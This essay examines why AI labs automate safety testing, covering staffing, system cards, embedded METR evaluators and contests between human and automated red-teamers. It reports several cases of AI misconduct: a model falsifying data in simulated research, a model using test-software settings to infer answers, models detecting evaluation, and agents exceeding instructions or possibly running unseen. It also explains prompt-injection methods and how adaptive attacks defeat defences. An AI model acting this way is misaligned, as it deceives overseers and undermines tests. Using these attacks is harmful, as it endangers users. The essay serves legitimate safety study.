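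OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing these rules, says that the expert studies check whether the automated tests are "measuring the right things". The rules call these studies periodic, but the procedure for judging a model sets no schedule for them. The reviewers have most reason to request one when the automated scores look worrying, but a test that misses a dangerous ability gives a low score, which would not worry them. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the automated tests as "cheap" and the expert studies as rigorous but less frequent, though OpenAI's own argument was about pace rather than price.

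The pace of releases and the shortage of evaluators are hard to separate, because faster releases require more evaluation work. If an expert study occupies ten people for three weeks, a lab that releases a model every 12 weeks needs those people a quarter of the time, while a lab that releases one every three weeks needs them all the time. The faster schedule quadruples the demand for experts, and if the lab can't find them, it has a shortage. Hiring could fix that shortage, but it wouldn't help a lab that wants an answer in three days, because the study takes three weeks however many teams are available.

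The framework allows for outside evaluators being unavailable. If a model needs deeper testing, OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and it will have them test its safeguards if high-quality testing is available. This resembles the exception in the EU Code of Practice for developers that search for an evaluator and find none. But "available" could equally refer to qualified staff, time, a suitable method or a willing organisation. The framework also doesn't call for a model to replace a missing evaluator.

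Automated tests depend on experts too. According to the framework, domain experts developed OpenAI's biological tests, which cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, said that many experts have to supply the first examples and principles in each field before anyone can train an automated red-teaming tool on them. A shortage of experts could therefore delay automation in the fields where labs most want it.

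OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) keeps the same division and adds that some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. Experts therefore still have to assess the models that score well, and there will be more of those as models improve.

By August 2026 OpenAI was making a more ambitious argument. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, so that safeguards would improve as models did. By then its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability in the framework. Hiring more human experts won't help much if they can't keep up with the models they are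 defending against.

The monitoring system in the same post is the most convincing example of the volume argument. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system pages staff for the most serious alerts, and they are supposed to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. No company could employ enough people to inspect every token, but a fairly small team might be able to handle the most serious alerts. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the division between automated tests and deep dives may change.

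### Anthropic's reasons for Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's main argument for automating, made when it released Petri, is that the "sheer volume and complexity" of what a model might do far exceeds what researchers can test by hand. Hiring more researchers would help, but they could never test everything, because the possible combinations of users, tools and instructions are practically endless. Automation can't test everything either, and Anthropic acknowledged that the 111 scenarios in its first trial were too few to explore many unusual cases.

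Petri lets one researcher cover more by cutting each test to "minutes of hands-on effort". Saving researchers' time makes sense when staff are scarce, but also when they are expensive or have better things to do. Anthropic's argument is closer to a shortage argument than anything in OpenAI's post on GPT-Red, though Anthropic never says that it has trouble hiring.

Anthropic also hoped that outside researchers would adopt Petri, because it argued that "No single organization can comprehensively audit" every way an AI system might fail. A small university group that could not spare an engineer to build simulated companies and inboxes can now run such tests. This kind of automation lets more people evaluate models, even if each lab needs fewer people for a given test.

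Anthropic's reasons for Bloom have more to do with how quickly tests go out of date. It says evaluations take a long time to develop and may then become obsolete. Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, and Anthropic's researchers used it to produce four sets of tests in a few days. A larger staff could replace old tests faster, but each new fixed question set would start to age once published.

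Neither tool removes the need for researchers. Anthropic found Petri most valuable when people read the transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores. Less than four months after the first release, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and tried to make the tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to detect that they were being tested.

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff working under time pressure had used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence the tests, though it didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. Admitting to time pressure reflects poorly on a safety process, which makes the admission more believable than most. More staff or a later release date might have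 relieved the pressure.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the welfare of red-teamers

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) identifies three common arguments for automation: it saves money and time, protects workers from harmful material, and allows testing on a larger scale. The paper cites *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Ethan Perez and others, mostly at DeepMind, for the first argument, and *AART* (2023), by researchers at Google, for the second.

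Meta and Microsoft have made similar arguments. *MART* (2023), a Meta paper on automated attacks, described manual red-teaming as costly. Microsoft's AI red team recommended automation to cover more risks in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It also argued that people remain essential, partly because models are unreliable judges of specialised material in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and it treated the need for experts in those fields as a reason to limit automation there.

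Concern for workers is the only common reason unrelated to the amount of testing. Red-teamers may spend their days reading descriptions of violence and abuse or prompting models to produce them, which can cause secondary trauma, or distress from exposure to other people's suffering. Zhang and colleagues add that writing similar prompts repeatedly is tiring, and that employers may expect workers from marginalised groups to keep drawing on their own painful experiences. Automation can reduce workers' total exposure, whereas hiring more people would spread about the same total among more of them.

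Protecting workers' welfare is a good reason to automate tests for hate speech or graphic violence. It matters little for tests of whether a model leaks a file or writes insecure code, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention it in their posts on GPT-Red, Petri and Bloom. It therefore probably explains little of the recent automation at those two companies.

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft Research, also worry about how automation affects the workers who remain. They cite content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media. Platforms automated much of this work to cut costs and review more posts, and Zhang and colleagues think this may have led to harsher treatment of moderators, who had to work faster without more support. Many moderators left, and some sued. Automated filters could also add to the work by flagging harmless posts, including posts on LGBTQ+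 subjects, which people then had to check.

The paper calls for tools that make red-teamers more skilled and leave important decisions to them. Software could introduce new workers to disturbing material gradually, blur or redraw upsetting images while keeping them recognisable, or produce variations on an expert's prompt. The paper doesn't show that AI red-teamers have suffered as moderators did, and a well-paid security researcher has much more bargaining power than a contractor who reviews posts. But if automation makes the job worse or removes the simple work beginners learn from, it could create a shortage of red-teamers at a lab that didn't have one.

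### Where a lab says that expertise is scarce

OpenAI came closest to naming a shortage in its November 2025 post on external testing, where it explained why outside assessors had reviewed its gpt-oss experiments instead of repeating them. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, which it said takes infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". The assessors reviewed the experiments over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its final procedure after hearing their advice. The shortage changed the assessors' role, but OpenAI did not automate their work. OpenAI's statement also implies that the major labs already have such experts, which is consistent with METR's difficulty in hiring them away.

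The table lists the reasons for automating that appear in the companies' documents and research papers discussed above. A dash means the reason does not appear there, though the company may have given it elsewhere.

| Lab | Speed | Volume or breadth | Cost | Worker welfare | Shortage of skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Briefly | – | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
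| Google and DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Meta | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | Yes | – | – | – |

The empty last column is only weak evidence against the shortage explanation. A lab that admitted it couldn't hire enough evaluators would invite customers and regulators to ask why it was still releasing models on schedule. It would also tell its competitors which employees to recruit. Saying that its tests need to scale is much safer, and that could be true whether the lab has plenty of evaluators or hardly any.

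The reasons that do appear in the table also deserve some skepticism. Many come from the people who built the tools, who want the older method to look slow. A company that automates mainly to save money also has a motive to call the result a safety gain. Admissions that make a company look worse, such as OpenAI's 2024 statement that automated attacks lacked variety, deserve more weight.

Labs also partly choose their own pace, and one that gives frequent releases as its reason for automating could also release models less often. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured and red-teamed its research systems.

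## What labs have changed in staffing, testing time and outside access

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave people to test new models. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for o3, a model built to reason at length. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays the view of the newspaper's eight sources that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests.

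OpenAI says better tools made a shorter schedule possible, while the testers say competition shortened the schedule and OpenAI ran whatever tests still fitted. Neither side says OpenAI looked for testers and couldn't find them. "Fewer resources" could mean fewer people, but OpenAI was by then a $300 billion company, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and could have paid for more.

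One current tester called the cut in testing time reckless, which suggests that automation has not made up for the lost time. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A fixed question set can run in an hour, but it covers only the dangers that somebody has already thought of. Testers who want more time may overstate what they lose without it, so their complaints are better evidence of how much time they get than of how the shorter schedule affects what they find.

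OpenAI had already shortened its testing when it published its revised Preparedness Framework, four days after the story appeared. In the framework, OpenAI argued that frequent releases need tests that scale.

### System cards from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

System cards allow a comparison over more years, although the companies have changed what they count. For GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI reported more than 50 outside experts. For GPT-4o in 2024, it reported more than 100 outside red-teamers, who worked in four phases to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safeguards while OpenAI's staff were still building them. For ChatGPT Agent in 2025, 16 researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test it, and OpenAI's wider network of red-teamers submitted 110 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names organisations but does not give the total number of people involved.

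| Model | Outside testers | Fields with human experts | Automated tests | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | More than 50 experts | Alignment, cybersecurity, biology, international security | Set prompts, with classifiers scoring many answers | About six months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | More than 100 red-teamers | Violence, self-harm, misinformation and others | Fixed tests, some based on red-teamers' findings | Four phases, March to June |
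| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | 16 researchers with PhDs, plus a wider network | Biology, prompt injection | Fixed tests, including harmful image requests | 40 hours for the 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Outside red-teamers, assessors and experts; no count | Biology, AI research | Fixed tests, automated audits | Throughout training; no figure for outsiders |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Five named organisations and four unnamed firms; no head count | Biology, hacking, alignment | Attacker models, simulated office work, model graders, fixed tests | Three days for Apollo Research; "limited" for UK AISI |

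The entries for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's account of its release decision, which lists kinds of evidence but doesn't give the number of people or hours.

The number of outside organisations has grown. Astra's five named testers are UK AISI, Apollo Research, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and two security companies, Irregular and Gray Swan. The four unnamed firms may overlap with them. The time for at least some outsiders has fallen from months to days. OpenAI stopped reporting how many people did the testing, so it's impossible to tell whether the total hours of human testing rose or fell. The four firms also combine "human expertise with automated testing methods", so even a head count would no longer measure human work well.

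Differences between the models also make the comparison harder. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, whereas Astra can work for hours with tools, and OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability at the most serious level in its framework. A more dangerous model should get more testing of every kind. The companies also choose what to include in the cards, and five cards from two companies can't represent the whole industry.

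The growth in automated testing is easier to see. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 hours on A100 chips or their equivalent, enough to run 1,000 chips for more than eight days. The estimate counts only the computing used to run the model under attack, not the models attacking it. By comparison, if the 16 researchers who tested ChatGPT Agent each used all 40 of their allotted hours, they worked a total of 640 hours, or about four months for one full-time employee.

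At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $200,000 to $400,000, roughly a year's pay for one METR researcher. This again suggests that OpenAI wasn't mainly trying to save on wages.

### How experts contributed to GPT-6 Astra's tests

If a shortage of skilled evaluators is pushing labs toward automation, they should have automated their biological tests more than most others. Astra's biological tests run automatically, but they depend heavily on experts' earlier work.

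OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. In one, the model answers 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions for SecureBio. The 36 virologists who then took the test for comparison averaged 22.1%, and Astra scored 55.8%. For two other tests, OpenAI recruited 19 and 12 PhD scientists to set the human standard. The 67 experts on these three panels did their work once, and OpenAI can reuse the results with every new model.

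This saves a great deal of expert time, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests because models may be close to the highest score the questions can measure. Replacing them will take either more experts or another source of correct answers.

OpenAI has introduced three tests for a higher level of danger, at which a model could help an expert create a new threat. The model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, and a program compares its predictions with the measurements, so OpenAI doesn't need virologists to grade the answers. It did need experts to decide what score should cause concern, and it surveyed 14 of them, but it still describes the thresholds as preliminary and hard to set. It also brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to discuss which abilities to test.

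One of the tests OpenAI is dropping was more automated. It had a model design DNA sequences, then scored them using other models' predictions of how well they would work. OpenAI worried that a high score might only mean that Astra had learned to reproduce the scoring models' mistakes, and it now prefers tests based on real experiments. It is also dropping a second test, partly because staff read the transcripts and found that some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many answers were correct.

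These decisions count against the shortage explanation but don't refute it, because OpenAI pulled back from automated scoring in a field with few experts. A lab short of biologists might try using a model as the judge, find that it didn't work and go back to evidence from people. The laboratory data also reduces the need for expert graders, whatever OpenAI's reason for adopting it.

Automation has gone further in security. Attacker models tested Astra's safeguards, and they had access to its private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety rules, which ordinary attackers don't have. In hacking tests, a program can often check whether the model obtained a hidden piece of text that only a successful attack would reveal. Security specialists are expensive, so a shortage of them could explain this automation too, as could the ease of checking results.

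Experts still took part in the hardest hacking tests. OpenAI asked the model Astra to break into a widely used browser while specialists supervised. They could intervene for safety and check the result, but they couldn't suggest ideas, because OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do alone. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The specialists then realised that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to break the public release. A program that checked only whether the first attack ran would have overstated what the model had done.

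Tests of Astra's general conduct relied on automation mostly because of their size. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its programmers' work and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each one in a simulated workspace. One model simulated the software tools, and a second looked for misconduct. At ten minutes each, reading all 108,436 results would take one person about nine years of full-time work. The second model found 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. A small team would find it hard to read enough results to measure such rare behaviour.

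Outside testers used automation in much the same way, and the short schedule gave them a stronger reason to do so. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read for only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate per run, the chance of seeing even one case in 100 runs would have been about 16%. Automation made the finding possible, but Apollo still thought the low rate was little evidence of whether Astra was well aligned, because the testing period was short and, in some settings, Astra mentioned in half of the samples that it might be under evaluation.

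UK AISI also ran out of time and couldn't finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during longer tasks. It had built a new test from recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, and used a version of Petri to simulate the internet and the targets. The institute had the staff to design a good test and the tools to run it many times, so more time would have helped it more than extra staff or tools.

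In all of these fields, people designed the tests, set the standards or checked suspicious results, while programs did most of the repetitive work. That suggests experts have moved to different tasks, though it doesn't show how many are still employed. One panel of experts can write a reusable test that makes several later panels unnecessary, so demand for experts could fall even if every test still depends on them.

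### Models that help to run their own evaluations

Claude Opus 4.6 helped debug its own evaluations, and Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Anthropic also pointed to time pressure, warning that teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand while "development timelines remain compressed".

A shortage of skilled evaluators is a weak explanation here, because the staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, for work that many software engineers could do. A larger team would probably have used it too, since it makes each engineer faster.

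The same system card contains evidence that automation can increase the need for expert judgment. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on one hacking benchmark, and Anthropic said its existing tests could no longer track progress in that field. The model also did well enough on research tasks that the results were inconclusive, so Anthropic asked 16 employees whether it could fully replace an entry-level researcher. None thought it could. The company said future assessments of research ability "may also need to depend more on expert judgments", as its assessments of other risks already did.

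Those 16 people work for the company whose model they were judging, and some thought better supporting software might already change the answer. Their judgment is still useful, but it is hard for an outsider to check, whereas a benchmark can be rerun.

For biology, Anthropic continued to test its models with people. It ran an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful to the expert participants than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although its higher scores on a set of automated biology tasks would have suggested the opposite. The model also made critical errors that would have caused laboratory protocols to fail.

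Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who might use a model to build a weapon, partly because it lacked access to restricted information. More biologists would not have solved that problem. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded that the field needed evaluators with security clearances who could see classified intelligence. Such people are presumably far rarer than virologists, and an unclassified model can't supply what they know. Wildeford praised Anthropic for disclosing so much but argued that disclosure could not replace outside evaluators with real authority.

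OpenAI also uses its models to help test their successors. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the simulated tasks for Astra looked real, and an older model checked Astra's reasoning for signs that it was considering how OpenAI would grade it. In one test of monitoring, staff reviewed the apparent failures by hand and found that most came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader rather than hidden reasoning by Astra. Without this review, OpenAI might have wrongly attributed those failures to Astra.

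### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta is the clearest case of a company automating work its employees already did. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews in which staff checked planned product changes for harm to privacy, young users and the wider public. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of risks to deal with before launch. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people for new or complicated ones, but NPR reported that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety.

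In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Its chief compliance officer for products told staff that the company had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent automated process and no longer needed as many people in some roles. Speed and cost explain this decision much better than a shortage of reviewers does, because a company short of reviewers would have been more likely to move them to difficult cases than to lay them off.

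Meta's case is only loosely comparable to safety evaluation. Most of its reviewers judged product features, which takes knowledge of privacy law and company policy, and few could have tested a model for hacking ability. Meta might treat scarce AI evaluators differently. Still, the case shows that a large AI company will automate risk work even without a shortage of people to do it, and that the people who did the work don't always move to designing and checking the new system.

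### Evaluators inside the labs

While labs were automating more tests, some also gave outsiders much better access. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), by early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all sharing their most capable internal models with METR, along with private information about how the labs used them.

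That work led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whole companies instead of individual models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without their developers' knowledge, at least on a small scale. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, without tying it to product launches, so the evaluators don't have to finish before a release date. This avoids part of the problem Apollo and UK AISI had with Astra.

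In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He wanted the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities, and the evaluators would check that companies were doing so. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work on these terms. The team has six members, equal to about a sixth of METR's staff that summer.

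The METR team has company laptops, desks and internal tools, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

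Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks the arrangement will make evaluators less willing to criticise. He told Krywko that people who share an office and go to staff drinks come to see the employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also objected to the company's right to remove information. Amodei had promised that Anthropic wouldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expected such decisions to be political and commercial.

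METR's first results, published on 5 November, give both sides some support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR would have been unlikely to publish the second finding if its evaluators had come to side with the company.

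METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which may well be true. METR was free to share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which makes METR's independence even more important.

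These arrangements are hard to explain if labs are simply replacing people with models wherever people are scarce. The evidence of a shortage is strongest for experienced evaluation researchers, yet Anthropic brought in six more of them in response to growing concern about its models. Its stated reason was accountability. Anthropic wants the public to believe conclusions that it can't fully document, and a model that it built and controls can't provide independent support for those conclusions.

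Anthropic may also have had to let METR in. A string of incidents since late August, in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, had increased calls for independent checks. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how it would staff its testing without such pressure.

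The search for outside evaluators has also spread beyond the small group of AI safety organisations. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture, a very large consulting firm, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and should hold no shares in the company they assess. Accenture can supply far more people than METR can, but most of them will have less experience of how these tests go wrong.

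Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic can question its engineers, but has to rerun the same test to find out whether a model has changed since the last visit. Software repeats tests more consistently than people do.

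## Contests between human and automated red-teamers

Red-teaming is the easiest part of safety evaluation to turn into a contest, because a program can often check whether an attack worked. Studies that gave people and models the same targets have produced contradictory results. In a contest reported in October 2025, people broke every defence they faced, while an automated attacker failed in nearly a third of the cases both attempted. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-Red had found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

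If the second result is fair, a lab that has GPT-Red has little reason to hire people to write prompt injections, no matter how many are available. Whether it is fair depends on what OpenAI trained GPT-Red to do, what the human red-teamers were trying to do, and how the researchers counted each side's successes.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and had the attacker play against defender models that were also learning, a method called self-play.

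Each round begins with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching the web or editing code. The training software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It submits a final version when it chooses to stop or runs out of time, and only that version counts.

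Wallace and colleagues use both programs and model graders to reject attacks that break the rules, and these attacks earn no reward. For example, GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's own standing instructions. If an attack follows the rules, GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and still completes its original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

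When the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red's success rate drops until it finds another. Early in training it told the defender to ignore its previous instructions, but its later attacks were much more elaborate. The researchers also tried training only the attacker, which became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against unfamiliar ones.

When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one type of attack, much like the automated attackers OpenAI had described in 2024. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test, the researchers trained an attacker against nine models, then took the attacks that had beaten one model and tried them on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

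### What the 84% and 13% measure

The human results come from a contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran in late 2025 with sponsorship from UK AISI and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. In most scenarios, participants had to plant text that made a model both do something harmful and hide it from the user. OpenAI rebuilt the contest on its own systems and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

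OpenAI's announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios, but the contest data doesn't fit that description of the 13%. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from the successful attacks, keeping at most nine for each model in each scenario, and they kept 109 on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could have supplied only 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, or 35%. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model.

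The 13% also can't be the share of individual attempts that worked, since that was only 8.5% for the most vulnerable model in the contest. Wallace and colleagues compare *average* attack success rates. They took contest scenarios that came with human-written attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The 13% may therefore be how often the original attacks worked when OpenAI ran them on GPT-5.1. If OpenAI used the whole benchmark, about 96% of those attacks came from people attacking other models, whereas GPT-Red wrote all of its attacks for GPT-5.1. However, every attack in the benchmark had worked at least once, so the average participant's attacks would have worked less often.

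Even if people broke half of the scenarios, GPT-Red's 84% would still be a clear win, but by a much smaller margin than the one in the headline.

Much of GPT-Red's advantage comes from being able to test its drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people on average when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It improved a great deal, without further training, when it could query the target. GPT-Red did even better with the same number of queries, and it also tended to query the target more often.

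The contestants could test their drafts too, and they made about four attempts for every one they submitted for judging. But they saw only how the model behaved. During training, GPT-Red often also received the probabilities the target had assigned to each piece of text, which can show that a failed attack came close.

The organisers had also done part of the red-teamers' job by choosing the user's task, where the attack would go and the harm it should cause. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red may not generally be better than people, because people might find scenarios or kinds of attack that it has missed. OpenAI has seen people make this kind of discovery. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech features revealed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

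Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red can be inventive. OpenAI credits an early version with discovering a new class of attack, in which the planted text resembles the target's own private reasoning. GPT-Red may well have found the idea independently, but people in the Gray Swan contest had used a similar one. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to sort the contest attempts into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%.

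### The contest that people won

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the contrary result. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Milad Nasr later worked on GPT-Red. The team tested 12 published defences, such as filters that look for planted instructions and extra training that teaches a model to ignore them.

The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often after testing against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues used attackers that adapted to each defence, and these broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, one of the defences, had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks, but an automated search that revised its attacks after each failure succeeded against it in 96% of cases.

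The team ran an online contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge. In 29 scenarios, the researchers could compare participants directly with the automated search, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite its most promising attacks. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

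This comparison favours people, because it sets hundreds of them against a single run of one search program. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have benefited considerably from several independent runs, since its results varied so much. They also compared it with the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the search, at 69%, beat the other two. It trailed the best person by only about two scenarios, so it was already close to a very good human attacker in 2025.

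The contest's automatic scoring sometimes failed, and the organisers had human judges settle appeals. The researchers also checked the automated attacker's successful attacks by hand because, unlike a contestant with money at stake, it would not dispute a wrong score unless someone built that into the system.

The two contests conflict less than they seem to. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search, which relied on a model not specially trained for red-teaming. The counting rules also differ. Nasr and colleagues credited people with a scenario if anyone succeeded, while OpenAI probably averaged over attacks. In one of the 2025 challenges, only about 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 mini worked, yet people had beaten every challenge by the end, so the same group's success rate could be reported as either 0.2% or 100%.

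The lesson about fixed lists also applies to OpenAI's newer models. When the company replayed human attacks from the Gray Swan contest on GPT-5.6, none of them still worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks for the same scenarios, succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts. People might also do better than the replayed attacks if they could write new ones for GPT-5.6.

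### People who automate their attacks

A third study, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about people, although it appears to show automation winning easily. It analysed 13 months of activity on Crucible, a public website where users try to trick AI models into revealing secrets or breaking their rules. Dreadnode, which runs the site, reported success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

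These figures show how often a user who took on a challenge eventually solved it. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded. A case counts as automated if the user appeared to have run a script at some point. More than half of the 347 automated cases also involved manual work, and these mixed cases succeeded less often (63.1%) than the purely automated ones (76.9%).

Users also chose their own methods, so the two groups probably differed in skill and determination. Somebody who writes a script to attack a chatbot is likely to be more experienced than somebody who types a few messages and leaves. The researchers also labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so many people who gave up quickly would count as manual failures. For less obvious cases they relied partly on two AI models, which classified 580 and 881 sessions as automated.

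The study does show that scripts are useful for making many attempts. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. In one challenge, the successful attack came on the 614th request, long after most people would have given up. But manual solutions tended to be faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people tend not to automate easy challenges.

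*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites the 69.5% and 47.6% figures as a reason to let AI agents do the red-teaming. That goes further than the evidence, since people controlled the scripts and could decide what to try next. The same paper cites a more relevant test, AIRTBench, in which AI models worked through 70 red-teaming challenges by themselves. The best model solved 61%, and on difficult tasks the models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators.

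| Comparison | People | Automated attackers | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, everyone together | 100% | 69% | Scenarios in which anyone succeeded |
| Nasr and colleagues, best individual | 75% | 69% | Scenarios solved by one person or one program |
| Mulla and colleagues | 47.6% | 69.5%, all of them people using scripts | Challenges that a user eventually solved |
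| Wallace and colleagues | 13% | 84% | Described as scenarios; probably an average over attacks |

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Nasr and colleagues give two general reasons for caution when comparing human and automated red-teamers. Open contests attract beginners as well as experts, so the average attempt is a poor guide to what a skilled person can do. A program may also need many more attempts than a person and still finish sooner, so neither the number of attempts nor the success rate per attempt is a good measure of efficiency.

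Their own contest shows how much a success rate can depend on who takes part. In one challenge, 9.3% of submissions tricked Gemini 2.5 Flash when it had no protection. When the organisers added a filter designed to catch such attacks, the figure rose to 23.8%. This is probably because the two versions attracted different people or different amounts of effort, or because participants had learned from the first version, rather than because the filter made the model more than twice as easy to trick.

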